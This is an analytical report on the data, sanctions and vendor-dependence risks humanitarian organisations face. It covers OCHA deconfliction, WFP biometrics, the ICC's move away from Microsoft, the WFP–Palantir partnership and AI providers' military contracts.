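Aid organisations sometimes give armies data on where they work so that commanders do not bomb them by mistake. They do this through a notification system, also called deconfliction. OCHA has run one in Syria since 2014. An organisation fills in a form with the coordinates of a hospital or the details of a convoy and emails it to OCHA, which forwards it to the warring parties without checking it. Military planners can then add the site to a no-strike list. OCHA has also run such systems in Lebanon, Yemen and Ukraine.

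Commanders can use errors in the forms as an excuse to ignore them. In Syria, aircraft also bombed hospitals whose coordinates the UN had passed on. Those attacks show that sharing a hospital's location does not protect it from an air force willing to hit it. They do not prove that pilots used the forms to find their targets, because pilots could often have found a hospital without them.

Some researchers have proposed replacing the emails with a direct connection to the AI systems that armies use to analyse intelligence. An organisation would submit a hospital's position using digital credentials issued by the army. The software would check the credentials, then compare the position with satellite images, public photos, intercepted calls and informants' reports. It would send the organisation confirmation that the entry was accepted or rejected, and could also send warnings about unexploded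 bombs.

This could help a mobile clinic that moves every few days, since a person might take too long to check each new position. The records would also help investigators, because if an army bombed a clinic that its own system had confirmed an hour earlier, its commanders could hardly claim they didn't know about it. But nobody has published a test of such a connection in a war, and even its proponents accept that a confirmation would not guarantee safety.

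The connection would also create new risks. To confirm that a building is a hospital, an army would have to watch it and perhaps listen to calls from it, which could reveal that an enemy commander was being treated there. If the software wrongly flagged a genuine clinic as doubtful, planners might trust the clinic less than if nobody had reported it. False entries could make the system's data unreliable. An organisation that held credentials from one army might look like that army's partner, especially if the other side had no comparable system.

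The organisation would appear less partial if it sent the same coordinates to every side that could attack the site. It can also leave patients' names and phone numbers out of the notice, because a pilot doesn't need them to avoid a building. It still can't check what an army's software does with the coordinates.

### Biometrics or minimal collection

Biometric registration is most useful where people can register several times under different names, or where officials can invent recipients. If 10,000 of a programme's 100,000 rations go to duplicate or invented names, removing those names frees food for 10,000 more people. This makes the aid more impartial and lowers the cost per person reached.

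Debriefer reports that WFP was confident biometrics would get food to the most deserving people in Yemen and prevent diversion. A fingerprint check confirms that the person collecting a ration is the person who registered, but it cannot detect that an official registered friends ahead of hungrier neighbours, or stop a militia from taking the food outside the distribution site. Of the abuses WFP had found in Yemen, biometrics would therefore have worked better against falsified records than against manipulated selection or the sale of food.

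The amount of data an organisation needs depends on what it wants to check. To confirm someone's identity, staff compare one finger with one stored print. A card in the recipient's pocket can hold that print, so the organisation doesn't need a central database. To find people who registered twice, it has to compare everyone with everyone else, which normally means keeping all the prints together. For N people, that means:

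Number of pairs = N × (N − 1) / 2

A register of 100,000 people contains about 5 billion pairs of people, and a register of 9 million, the number planned in Yemen, contains about 40 trillion. If the software wrongly matched one pair in a billion, it would flag about five pairs in the smaller register and 40,500 in the larger one. Staff would have to review each case or cut off people who had done nothing wrong. Collecting all ten fingerprints and both irises would make such errors rarer, but anyone who stole the register would then have more biometric data about each person.

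People cannot change their fingerprints as they can a phone number, so a stolen biometric register may remain dangerous long after the programme ends. This is a strong reason to avoid a central biometric database unless duplicate registration is common and simpler checks have failed.

If WFP stopped collecting details such as pregnancy or disability, it might miss some of the people with the most urgent needs. It said in its annual reports that the Gaza app helped it find the people at greatest risk, such as households headed by women. As a partial solution, a nurse could check the pregnancy and record only a priority level. Staff could also overwrite a family's old location whenever it moved. A thief would then learn less about each family, but auditors would find it harder to check whether the nurse had favoured her relatives.

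Access Now argues that only absolute operational necessity can justify collecting sensitive data digitally in such settings. It wants independent security audits and risk assessments first, but says these must not delay aid. Those demands could conflict in a sudden famine, and an organisation might have to start with paper lists or give food to everyone in an area. In Gaza, WFP suspended the app after the breach and said that food and cash would continue through its existing systems and that nobody would need to register again.

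## When a provider or its government withdraws the service

A government can also disrupt aid by making a vendor stop serving an organisation, even if it never sees the organisation's data. Vendors sometimes withdraw a service for their own reasons too. In *The SolarWinds hack*, Marelli distinguishes data sovereignty, which keeps other states from lawfully obtaining an organisation's data, from digital sovereignty, which also covers the hardware, software and networks the organisation depends on. A UN agency may have full legal protection for its archives and still find that its staff cannot log in. Marelli doubts that even the most powerful states can control all their technology, and recommends that aid organisations gradually reduce their dependence where they can.

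### How access can end

Sanctions forbid companies from dealing with named people, organisations or countries. Export controls restrict which technology companies may send to certain places or types of customer. The penalties can be heavy, so some companies stop providing a service before the law requires it.

A company can also act on its own policy. Microsoft (2023) says it suspended all new sales in Russia in March 2022. Stopping new sales harms a charity that is just opening an office more than one that already has its licences. A vendor can also end a service because a customer, even a government, has broken its terms. Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud and AI services after reviewing how the ministry used them (Microsoft, 2025).

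In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a place where it does not sell, such as China, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any organisation more than 50% owned by companies based in such places. Anthropic cited Beijing's power to demand data from such companies. Charities seldom have shareholders, so the 50% test will rarely apply to them, but the broader test of control might affect a relief agency founded by a government.

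The announcement also calls on AI companies to ensure the technology will "serve US and allied strategic interests". A commander fighting an American ally could quote that phrase to an aid worker at a checkpoint, and the aid worker would have no easy reply.

A charity can also lose a service because a vendor stops offering free licences or a donor stops paying for a licence. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company blocks customers whose payment method is from a country it does not support. A field office could therefore lose its account because it pays with a local bank card.

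### Where aid workers can use the main models

AI providers publish lists of the countries where people may use their models. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* covers the chatbot, and OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* covers the API. Google has a list for its Gemini API. In May and June 2026 they treated eight countries with wars, sanctions or both as follows:

| Country | ChatGPT and OpenAI API | Gemini API |
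|---|---|---|
| Sudan | Listed | Listed |
| Yemen | Listed | Listed |
| Ukraine | Listed, "with certain exceptions" | Listed |
| Afghanistan | Listed | Not listed |
| Myanmar | Listed | Not listed |
| Syria | Not listed | Not listed |
| Iran | Not listed | Not listed |
| Russia | Not listed | Not listed |

Both companies are American and obey the same sanctions, so US law alone cannot explain why they differ on Afghanistan and Myanmar. A country can also stay off a list after the law changes. The United States ended its main sanctions programme on Syria in mid-2025, though some export controls remained. A year later, neither company listed Syria. Google suggests that people in unlisted places try its models through Vertex AI, its cloud service for businesses, so being unlisted does not always mean a complete ban. Anthropic bars companies based in Russia and Iran from its commercial services,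 according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025).

Suppose a logistics officer with a ChatGPT account flies from Jordan, which OpenAI supports, to Damascus. OpenAI warns that she may have trouble logging in there and that it may block or suspend her account. She may still get an error message after she returns to Jordan, in which case OpenAI advises her to clear her browser's cookies or try another browser.

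Her Syrian colleague is worse off because he has no supported country to return to. To use Claude, a person must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. Foreign staff can often meet these conditions again when they go home, but local staff who live in an unsupported country cannot.

OpenAI's rule also applies to customers who offer its services to others in unsupported places. If an aid organisation's chatbot runs on OpenAI's API and answers people in Syria, the organisation could lose its account, which may also serve people in Lebanon and Iraq.

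### Cut-offs that help one side more than the other

OpenAI's Ukrainian exceptions probably refer to Crimea and the Russian-occupied parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, which are under a US embargo. An aid worker in Kyiv can use ChatGPT to translate a medical leaflet, but one in occupied Donetsk probably cannot. The embargo is a lawful response to the occupation, but it restricts access to AI tools for the civilians who live there as well as for the occupying authorities.

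In Myanmar, a provider's list of supported countries can favour one side even though it treats the whole country alike. Some aid for areas outside the army's control comes over the border from Thailand, which is on Google's list. Staff in Thailand could use Gemini to plan those deliveries, while their colleagues in Yangon, who serve army-held areas, could not. A satellite internet company can have a similar effect by limiting its coverage to one side of a front line. That would cut off every online AI tool on the other side, even if no AI provider had withdrawn its service.

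Suppose an organisation has five workers on each side of a front line and receives 500 messages a day from each side. A worker can answer 100 a day with an AI tool or 40 without it. The provider then withdraws theService on the eastern side because a sanctioned group governs there.

| What the organisation does | Answers in the west | Answers in the east | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone in place | 500 | 200 | 700 |
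| Moves two workers east | 300 | 280 | 580 |
| Stops using the tool on both sides | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Moving two workers nearly closes the gap but leaves 120 more people a day without an answer. Giving up the tool makes the service exactly equal but leaves nobody in the east better off than if all the workers stayed in place. The organisation might also ask its western staff to answer eastern messages with the tool, if the provider's terms and the authorities on both sides allow it.

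### What humanitarian exemptions cover

UN Security Council Resolution 2664, adopted in December 2022, is the broadest exemption for aid. It applies to asset freezes, which forbid people to give money or other economic resources to anyone on a UN sanctions list. The resolution allows UN bodies, other international organisations and many charities that take part in UN-coordinated relief to provide the funds, goods and services needed for timely aid, even if some of the benefit reaches a listed group.

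The resolution does not mention software or cloud hosting, but "services" is a broad word. A cloud account that holds a food register would seem to qualify, because staff could not distribute the food on time without it. It would be harder to argue that a tool for polishing donor reports is necessary. The resolution applies only to UN asset freezes, so national sanctions need separate exemptions. The US Treasury added many for humanitarian work soon after the vote. Neither the resolution nor these exemptions remove export controls or change a company's list of supported countries.

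An exemption also permits a vendor to provide the service without requiring it to. A company may still refuse a small charity because checking the legal position would cost more than the charity pays. OpenAI's and Google's country lists contain no exception for aid organisations.

Governments sometimes explicitly exempt software from sanctions. When the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court on 9 October 2026, the Treasury also issued four general licences, which are standing permissions to do things the sanctions would otherwise forbid. One covers telecommunications and enterprise software, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026), a blog post that reproduces the Treasury's notice.

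*媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's summary of a Dutch newspaper story, describes that licence as open-ended and says it lets American companies supply, develop and maintain the court's software. A State Department spokesperson told the newspaper that Washington often grants exemptions when they suit American economic and security interests. An organisation that relies on such a licence therefore depends on the government that imposed the sanctions, which can also withdraw the licence.

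### The International Criminal Court and Microsoft

The International Criminal Court's dispute with the US government is the best-documented case of an international body at odds with the country whose software it relied on. Unlike an aid organisation, the court prosecutes people for war crimes and other atrocities, so it makes public accusations that a neutral organisation would avoid.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court's judges issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. Under the order, anyone who gave Khan "financial, material, or technological support" risked fines and prison. In May, *Trump’s sanctions on ICC’s chief prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* (Quell, 2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and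 that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Microsoft's account has changed since then. On 28 May 2025 Microsoft (2025) told Danish media that it had been in touch with the court throughout "the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official" and had never suspended its services to the court. Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that its president, Brad Smith, repeated this denial but would not explain how Khan had lost his email. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that in February 2026 Microsoft told a British parliamentary committee that the decision had been the court's, then apologised and asked for the record to be corrected.

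Microsoft's denial and the staff's account are compatible on one point, because a company can disconnect one official and keep serving everyone else. It remains unclear who made the decision about Khan's account. The court declined to comment.

Microsoft reportedly planned to handle such cases differently in future. Its lawyers had concluded that the company only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide which of their employees may use the platform. An aid organisation with a colleague under sanctions would then have to make this awkward decision instead of Microsoft, but the change would not help an organisation that was itself under sanctions.

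Some of the court's other losses came from people who did more than the order required. Two American human rights groups stopped working with the court, and employees at one stopped answering emails from court officials, for fear of the US government's reaction. An aid organisation under sanctions, or close to someone who is, could also lose suppliers and partners who are not legally required to leave.

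The International Criminal Court decided to move about 1,800 workstations from Microsoft's software to openDesk, an open-source office package, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform* reports that the court confirmed the plan. By 25 September 2026, the court no longer used Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026).

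The German government owns all of ZenDiS, the company that develops openDesk, according to DW. An aid organisation that made the same change would depend less on Washington and possibly more on Berlin, although other companies can also run open-source software. It would also lose some functions. Bern University of Applied Sciences' *openDesk Evaluation for City of Zurich* found that the package handled documents, email and video calls well or very well, but had no mobile apps of its own and lacked tools for managing staff devices. Those gaps would matter more to field teams who work from their phones than to lawyers in The Hague.

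Two weeks after news broke that the court had left Microsoft, the United States sanctioned the whole court. The sanctions cut it off from American banks and technology companies and gave businesses six months to end their dealings with it (Quell, 2026, *‘Piece by piece’*). *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) also warns of a licence that will expire. The six-month limit probably belongs to a different licence from the one covering software, which would explain why Sputnik reports no end date.

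Reboul wants the European Commission to activate the EU's blocking statute before then. The statute can forbid European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, and the Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". It could help keep a European bank or software company working with the court, but it could not make a provider in California answer the court's queries.

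In 2025 Microsoft promised to contest any government's order to stop its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary, as Fortune reported. That promise offers little to an office in Port Sudan, and even a customer in Europe could be without service while the case went on. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, reassured British MPs that its data centres there are "not on wheels", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), but a customer can lose the right to use a data centre that stays where it is.

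The legal scholar Benjamin Thorne thinks Washington "may see the ICC as an institutional pilot", according to the headline of *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), an interview with him. That is a prediction about other institutions, but the ICC case is weak evidence that aid organisations would be next, because Washington acted over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and relief work does not usually give a government that motive. The risk is higher for a group that also collects evidence of war crimes. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the United States would impose sanctions on organisations that work with the court, according to *ICC chief prosecutor Karim Khan removed from post over sexual misconduct allegations* (Quell, Lederer and Amiri, 2026).

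### The first hours and weeks

How much an organisation loses depends on what else runs through the same account. If it loses only a language model, its staff can still email each other and open their files. The table describes a worse hypothetical case, in which an organisation that distributes food and runs a chatbot gets its email, storage, logins and AI assistant from one vendor.

| Time | What staff lose | What may follow |
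|---|---|---|
| First hours | Email, logins and the chatbot | A convoy waits because nobody can open the message that cleared its route |
| First day | Shared files and recipient lists | Staff at a distribution point cannot check who should receive food |
| First week | Translation, document search and forecasts | Messages and medical referrals pile up |
| Later weeks | Settings, past conversations and links between systems | Staff rebuild the tools and test new ones in every language |

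The damage in the first hours depends partly on a team's habits. Staff can carry on with the day's distribution if they keep a printed list of recipients and checkpoint commanders' phone numbers. But if they use the vendor's login for other companies' software, they may lose access to that software too, even though nobody meant to withdraw it.

In the invented example, the eastern office's backlog then grows by 300 unanswered messages a day, reaching 2,100 after a week. Some will be about lost ration cards and can wait, but others may be from people asking where to take a wounded child. Without the tool, staff also take longer to find urgent messages, particularly in languages that few of them read.

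Replacing the AI model can take longer than replacing the email service. An organisation can open new mailboxes in a day, as Khan's move to Proton Mail suggests, but a new model may misinterpret a dialect that the old one handled correctly, so staff have to repeat their tests before using it to answer people in danger. They may also have lost the old test results if those were stored in the same account.

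The court had 20 months between the first sanctions on Khan and the sanctions on the whole institution, and used part of that time to replace its software. An aid organisation that lost its account overnight would have to do similar work during a food distribution, so an exit plan is most useful if staff have written and rehearsed it beforehand.

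## AI vendors that also work for armed forces

An aid organisation that keeps its account and protects its data can still have a problem with its vendor if the vendor also works for an army. The vendor often sells much the same product to both, since software that routes food trucks around a broken bridge can also route ammunition trucks. In *The 'Humanitarian Halo' When Tech Sells One Stack for Aid and War*, Patel and Bennett (2026) accept that satellite maps and dashboards can be useful after a disaster, but argue that aid workers can use such tools effectively only if the people affected trust that the technology is there to help them.

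### Four separate concerns

Critics of these vendors tend to raise several objections at once, and each one needs different evidence.

| Concern | What would happen | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation by association | People assume that the organisation sides with the vendor's military customers | Interviews with those people |
| Reuse | The vendor uses aid data, or what it learned from aid work, in a military product | Contracts, access logs, engineering records |
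| Influence | The vendor's staff or software affect where aid goes | Decisions that changed after the vendor arrived |
| Lock-in | The organisation wants to leave but cannot afford to | The cost and time of a replacement |

The risks of using a vendor that also works for armed forces can occur separately. For example, an obscure mapping company could reuse an organisation's data for years without harming the organisation's reputation, because nobody would know. A donation of a few laptops from a famous weapons maker could harm that reputation even if the laptops never left the organisation's office.

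### How WFP came to use Palantir

The partnership between WFP and Palantir raises all four concerns. Peter Thiel and Alex Karp co-founded Palantir, an American company, in 2003, and the CIA's venture capital arm gave it early funding. In July 2025 the U.S. Army merged 75 contracts into a single agreement with the company (U.S. Army, 2025). Britain's defence ministry awarded it a three-year contract worth £240.6 million without a competition, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to continue UK Ministry of Defense work in new three-year deal*. Palantir has also had a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry since January 2024.

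WFP began with a pilot in 2017. According to Common Dreams' *Breathtaking and Terrifying* (2019), it combined data on nutritional value, places of purchase, delivery times and food prices. An invented example shows how such data can save money. Suppose a country office needs to buy 1,000 tonnes of lentils, hands out 100 tonnes a week and has three weeks' stock left. Local lentils cost $900 a tonne and arrive within days, while imported ones cost $600 but take eight weeks. The office buys 500 tonnes locally to cover the five weeks between the end of its stock and the ship's arrival, and imports the rest. This costs $750,000 instead of the $900,000 it would cost to buy everything locally, and rations continue without interruption.

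In February 2019 WFP and Palantir announced a five-year partnership. WFP would use Foundry, Palantir's platform for combining data from many sources, so that headquarters and field staff could analyse operations in one place. The news agency IRIN put the partnership's value at $45 million, according to Statewatch's *New UN deal with data mining firm Palantir raises protection concerns*. WFP did not pay that sum. The Global Digital Justice Forum's open letter to WFP, *Drop Palantir* (2026), describes the agreement as pro bono, with Palantir donating its software and expertise. According to UN purchasing data quoted in the letter, WFP also gave Palantir $2.5 million in contracts for related support between 2017 and 2024.

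WFP built a system called DOTS on Foundry and now runs most of its worldwide logistics through it. DOTS tracks what food WFP moves, its origin and route, obstacles on the way, the transporter, and which partner hands the food out and where. According to WFP, DOTS helps staff find information quickly and anticipate problems. If a ship is late, for example, a planner can see which warehouses will run out and which trucks are free. Foundry counts as an algorithmic system under Coppi's broad definition, although it is not a chatbot.

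### The case for the partnership

WFP's main argument is that the software gets more food to more people for less money. Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics* reports WFP's estimate that the pilot saved $30 million. If that is roughly right, the pilot alone saved 12 times what WFP paid Palantir in support contracts up to 2024. The estimate is WFP's own, and WFP might have made part of the saving with other software. WFP also credits DOTS with helping it keep aid moving during the Covid-19 pandemic, when closed borders disrupted transport.

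WFP's second defence concerns privacy. In 2019 it said Palantir would not see data that anyone could link to individuals. Jean-Martin Bauer, WFP's director of food security and nutrition analysis, later told a UN committee that WFP's Palantir software handles "no beneficiary data, no personal identifying information". Management repeated the assurance in a letter to all staff. WFP also says the May 2026 breach in Gaza was not connected to Palantir's software.

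Palantir (2026) defended its general record in a letter published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group. The company wrote that it was founded to protect the United States from terrorism without compromising privacy and civil liberties, and that it strengthens the institutions that protect people's rights. The letter is not about WFP, but its defence is awkward for an organisation that has to look neutral, because Palantir describes its original purpose as the security of one state. Karp, as quoted in the open letter, went further and said that Palantir's mission is to "give an unfair advantage to America".

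### What auditors found

In May 2024, WFP's inspector general published an audit of how the agency managed risks from outside technology companies in general. The audit found that the agency still had no comprehensive framework for those risks, five years after it announced its partnership with Palantir (WFP, 2024).

A second audit, dated August 2025 and later leaked, examined the partnership itself. It rated the failures in privacy and risk management "high priority" and found that WFP had not adequately addressed the main privacy concerns that staff and outsiders had raised about DOTS. It also found no "clearly defined exit strategy". These criticisms carry more weight than campaigners' because the auditors work for WFP and could see documents that outsiders could not.

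Campaigners had asked some of the same questions in 2019. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019) warned of serious damage to the agency's reputation and objected that WFP had not disclosed how it chose Palantir. Its signatories also complained that outsiders could not verify the "checks and balances" WFP described. Freedom-of-information laws have forced some governments to release details of their Palantir contracts, but the UN has no equivalent duty, so outsiders learned of the 2025 findings only through the leak.

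### When WFP renewed the contract

WFP has since renewed the partnership for five years, but sources disagree about when. The open letter, written in September 2026, dates the renewal to July, while most of the other evidence points to August. *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (Tech for Bad, 2026), a petition created on 11 August, cites reports on 7 August by the broadcaster France24 and the news site PassBlue that WFP was still finalising the contract and would sign it that month. *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) also described WFP as preparing to renew on 10 August. Even the campaign's own sign-up page, *Endorsement* (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2026), places the renewal after the August reports.

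These accounts may all go back to the France24 and PassBlue investigation, and WFP has not published the contract. Still, WFP most likely signed later in August. The July date could refer to an internal approval or be a mistake. If August is right, WFP signed after the press had published the auditors' criticisms, which it had known about for about a year.

### Whether data about aid recipients pass through the software

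The strongest evidence against WFP's assurance comes from its own documents. Tech for Bad, a group that campaigns against ties between aid agencies and technology companies, studied them in June 2026. It found DOTS listed among the main applications used with SCOPE, WFP's database of aid recipients, for "data reconciliation". The New Humanitarian reports that a 2021 audit counted 63.8 million identities in SCOPE, of which WFP was actively managing about 20 million.

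Reconciliation could mean comparing the number of rations that SCOPE recorded in a town with the number that left the warehouse, which requires only two totals. It could also mean matching individual recipients to individual payments, which requires records about people. The phrase in WFP's documents fits either meaning, so it does not show that names or fingerprints enter Palantir's software.

Bauer's statement claimed both "no beneficiary data" and "no personal identifying information". Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* (2026) lists aggregate data about recipients among the information WFP collects in this system. If that is correct, the first claim is too broad, although the second could still be true. WFP could settle much of the dispute, without revealing anyone's details, by publishing a list of the fields that move between SCOPE and DOTS.

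Totals can also be sensitive in a war. Privacy International's *Palantir and the UN's World Food Programme are partnering* warned that someone could track the movements of whole communities, and that people would be easy to re-identify even without names. The arithmetic for a community is simple:

People fed = food delivered ÷ ration per person

If WFP delivers 45 tonnes a month to a village and each person gets 15 kilograms, the village has about 3,000 recipients. If the delivery rises to 60 tonnes and the ration stays the same, about 1,000 more people are getting food. Even without names, this data would give an army looking for families who had fled a rebel town a good idea where to search. An army with drones might be able to count the new tents itself, so the data would help it most where its drones could not see or where families were staying in other people's houses.

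Tech for Bad warned that data from WFP's partners might also end up in Foundry without their informed consent. A local charity that reports its distributions to WFP might therefore contribute data to a Palantir system it would never have chosen. The number of such charities may grow, since WFP is preparing to lead supply chain reforms across the UN.

### How a vendor could reuse aid data

A vendor can benefit from an aid organisation's work in several ways, and a contract can stop some of them more easily than others.

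| What the vendor keeps | Invented example | What a contract can do |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Delivery dates for each village | Forbid copying and require deletion |
| A trained model | A forecast of checkpoint delays, learned from aid convoys | Forbid training, and allow inspectors to check |
| A product feature | A screen that replans routes when a road closes | Restrict it, though the origin of a feature is hard to prove |
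| Experience | Engineers who know how convoys work in a war | Very little |

A 2020 legal review reportedly alerted WFP to wording that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". This could mean that the company may use WFP's data only to make WFP's own system run better, or that it may also use the data to improve products for all its customers, including armies. The public does not know which reading WFP and Palantir accepted, or whether the wording remained after the renewal.

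Critics concede that they have no evidence of military misuse. In the open letter, they describe how data on roads, population movements and food supplies could inform a strategy to control civilians' access to food, but acknowledge that "There is currently no proof that this has occurred". They fairly criticise WFP's secrecy for making misuse hard to detect, but secrecy is not evidence of misuse. A vendor can keep a separate, unconnected copy of its software for each customer. If Palantir does so, it could serve WFP and an army without either seeing the other's records.

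A contract also cannot exempt a company from its government's laws. American authorities can in some cases demand data that Palantir controls, under the same laws that apply to AI providers. The Swiss army feared that Palantir could pass its data to US agencies, according to Medact's *Palantir Briefing March 2026* (2026), though Palantir denies that this would happen. Unlike the Swiss army, WFP can object on the basis of UN immunity, but only if it learns of the demand.

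### Influence over where aid goes

Software can influence aid without anyone at the vendor intending it. If DOTS listed delayed deliveries by the value of the cargo, for example, planners with little time would deal with the expensive shipments first, and a cheap load of salt for a besieged town would wait. WFP could change the order if its own staff noticed the problem and understood the settings. The open letter argues that Palantir's business depends on making customers rely on its engineers. WFP has not published enough to judge how far this is true of DOTS, and no public evidence shows Palantir steering food towards one side of a war.

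WFP has little financial leverage over Palantir. WFP's support contracts averaged about $0.3 million a year, while Palantir's current contract with Britain's defence ministry is worth about $110 million a year. Losing WFP's name might matter more to Palantir, which can point to its work for the winner of the 2020 Nobel Peace Prize when critics bring up deportations and airstrikes.

In Gaza, Palantir reportedly has a more direct role. The US military set up a Civil-Military Coordination Center in southern Israel in October 2025 to help move aid and stabilise the territory. By December the centre had helped more than 30,000 truckloads, including commercial goods, enter Gaza, according to U.S. Central Command's *CMCC Achieves Gaza Support Milestone, Welcomes More Partners* (2025). Drop Site News, citing three diplomatic sources inside the centre, reported that Palantir had a permanent desk there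 and was supplying the technology to track aid deliveries.

If those sources are right, Palantir has worked on aid to Gaza for a military-led centre while also supplying WFP's logistics platform and working for Israel's defence ministry. Nobody has shown that data pass between these systems, but a WFP driver in Gaza would struggle to explain the difference to a resident who had heard only the company's name. Experts quoted by Drop Site feared that profit and training AI products were becoming more important at the centre than delivering aid. Their fear was about the centre's arrangements and is little evidence of how WFP uses DOTS.

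### Lock-in and the cost of leaving

Each system that WFP connects to DOTS makes Palantir harder to replace. As a rough guide:

Cost of leaving = number of connections × cost of rebuilding each one

If WFP added 20 connections a year and each cost $200,000 to rebuild (both invented figures), the five-year renewal would add $20 million to the cost of leaving the vendor. WFP would also have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, because a mistake during the change could leave a warehouse empty. These costs are easier to overlook when the software is donated, because the licence is free at the start and nobody compares that with the later cost of replacing the software.

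Martin and Tsui take the fact that the WFP's partnership with Palantir survived as a sign that objections cannot stop such deals (*Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*). However, other customers have left Palantir. France's internal security agency ended its contract in favour of a French competitor, ChapsVision (Glenton, *French intelligence agency drops far-right AI war firm Palantir*, 2026). Clients in New York reportedly chose not to renew their contracts because of the risk to their reputations, and the Dutch pension fund ABP sold its investment (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Investor pressure on Palantir builds*). Switzerland has turned Palantir down at least nine times (Global Justice Now, *No place for Palantir in a democratic Europe!*, 2026).

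Most of these examples do not show how hard it would be for WFP to leave. A pension fund can sell its shares in a day, and Switzerland never had to remove software it had rejected. The French agency is a closer comparison, but it has a rich state's money and engineers. *Armies, healthcare systems and intelligence services* (Grasso, 2026) reports that eleven European countries still have Palantir contracts, and Spain's government has had to promise the public a local alternative. A contract can at least include a planned exit point, as the one between Palantir and Britain's National Health Service does, according to Medact. The leaked audit suggests that WFP entered its new five-year term without a worked-out plan for leaving.

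### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

Palantir is well known for its military work, so WFP almost certainly knew about it. But military use of a vendor's products can also come to light long after an aid organisation has signed, as with Microsoft. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had stored recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Sources told the reporters that the army had used the recordings to prepare airstrikes.

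Three months earlier, Microsoft had published the result of an internal and external review, which found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, it ordered another review. In September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft kept working for Israel in other areas, including cybersecurity.

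Microsoft said it had examined its own business records and had not looked at the customer's files. An aid organisation would want the same restraint with its own files. But a cloud host that does not read its customers' data cannot easily find out that one of them is storing intercepted calls. Microsoft could therefore have conducted its first review honestly and still missed the calls. For the same reason, when an aid organisation asks a cloud host whether any military customer uses its services to target civilians, a truthful "not that we know of" is weak evidence that none does.

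The case also shows that a vendor can act against a military customer once it has evidence. Microsoft did so after journalists had gathered much of that evidence. There is no sign that Unit 8200 could see other customers' data, so an aid organisation that kept files on Azure faced mainly a risk to its reputation. That risk was probably small, because Microsoft's products are so widely used.

### OpenAI and the International Rescue Committee

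OpenAI moved into defence work while aid organisations were adopting its tools. In January 2024 it dropped the general ban on military use from its usage policy, but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons. In May 2024 the International Rescue Committee announced its education partnership with the company. OpenAI won a US defence contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and in early 2026 agreed to supply its models to the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense).

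A careful buyer in May 2024 would have noticed the change of policy but not the large contracts, which came later. Coppi sees a broader trend of technology companies replacing their human rights commitments with pitches to the defence sector and shrinking their human rights teams. The companies have not necessarily broken any promise to their aid customers, since few contracts forbid a vendor from taking other clients.

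The partnership nevertheless creates less dependence than WFP's. The committee's Signpost AI has tested models from three companies, and an organisation whose software is built to work with several models can drop one fairly quickly. The comparison below is a rough judgement based on public information.

| | WFP and Palantir | An aid office and Microsoft | International Rescue Committee and OpenAI |
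|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation by association | High: Palantir is famous for military work | Low: almost everyone is a customer | Moderate, and rising with the defence contracts |
| Reuse | Disputed contract wording | Little sign of it | No training on business data by default |
| Influence | Considerable: the system helps plan deliveries | Small | Some: the model words the answers |
| Lock-in | High | High | Lower if the software works with other models |

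### Which AI providers work for armed forces

An aid agency that switched from OpenAI to another leading American provider would still be using a vendor that does defence work. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI. It had already chosen Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in 2022 to supply its shared cloud. Meta has allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models since November 2024.

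AI vendors differ in which military uses they accept. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had a dispute because the company refused to let the department use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. An aid organisation might prefer a vendor that sets such limits. But neither limit rules out ordinary intelligence work in Yemen or Sudan, and a commander there is unlikely to distinguish between vendors that set these limits and those that don't.

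Companies elsewhere also have military ties. Mistral, the leading French developer, has an agreement to supply France's armed forces ministry. An American official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military. The allegation comes from a rival government, though Chinese law would make it hard for any company there to refuse. An aid organisation that switches to a French or Chinese provider would still share a supplier with an army, though a different one. In parts of the Sahel, where French troops fought for nearly a decade, a French provider could be more awkward than an American one.

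### Looking for a vendor with no military customers

For some types of tool, an organisation can find a supplier with no known military customers, but the alternative is usually lower in quality, less convenient or more expensive.

| Type of tool | Closest option | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Leading language model, run by the provider | None among the main American providers | Smaller providers usually offer weaker models |
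| Language model on the organisation's own machines | A model released by a university or non-profit | Weaker than the best commercial models, and needs technical staff |
| Cloud hosting | The UN's own computing centre | Mainly serves UN bodies |
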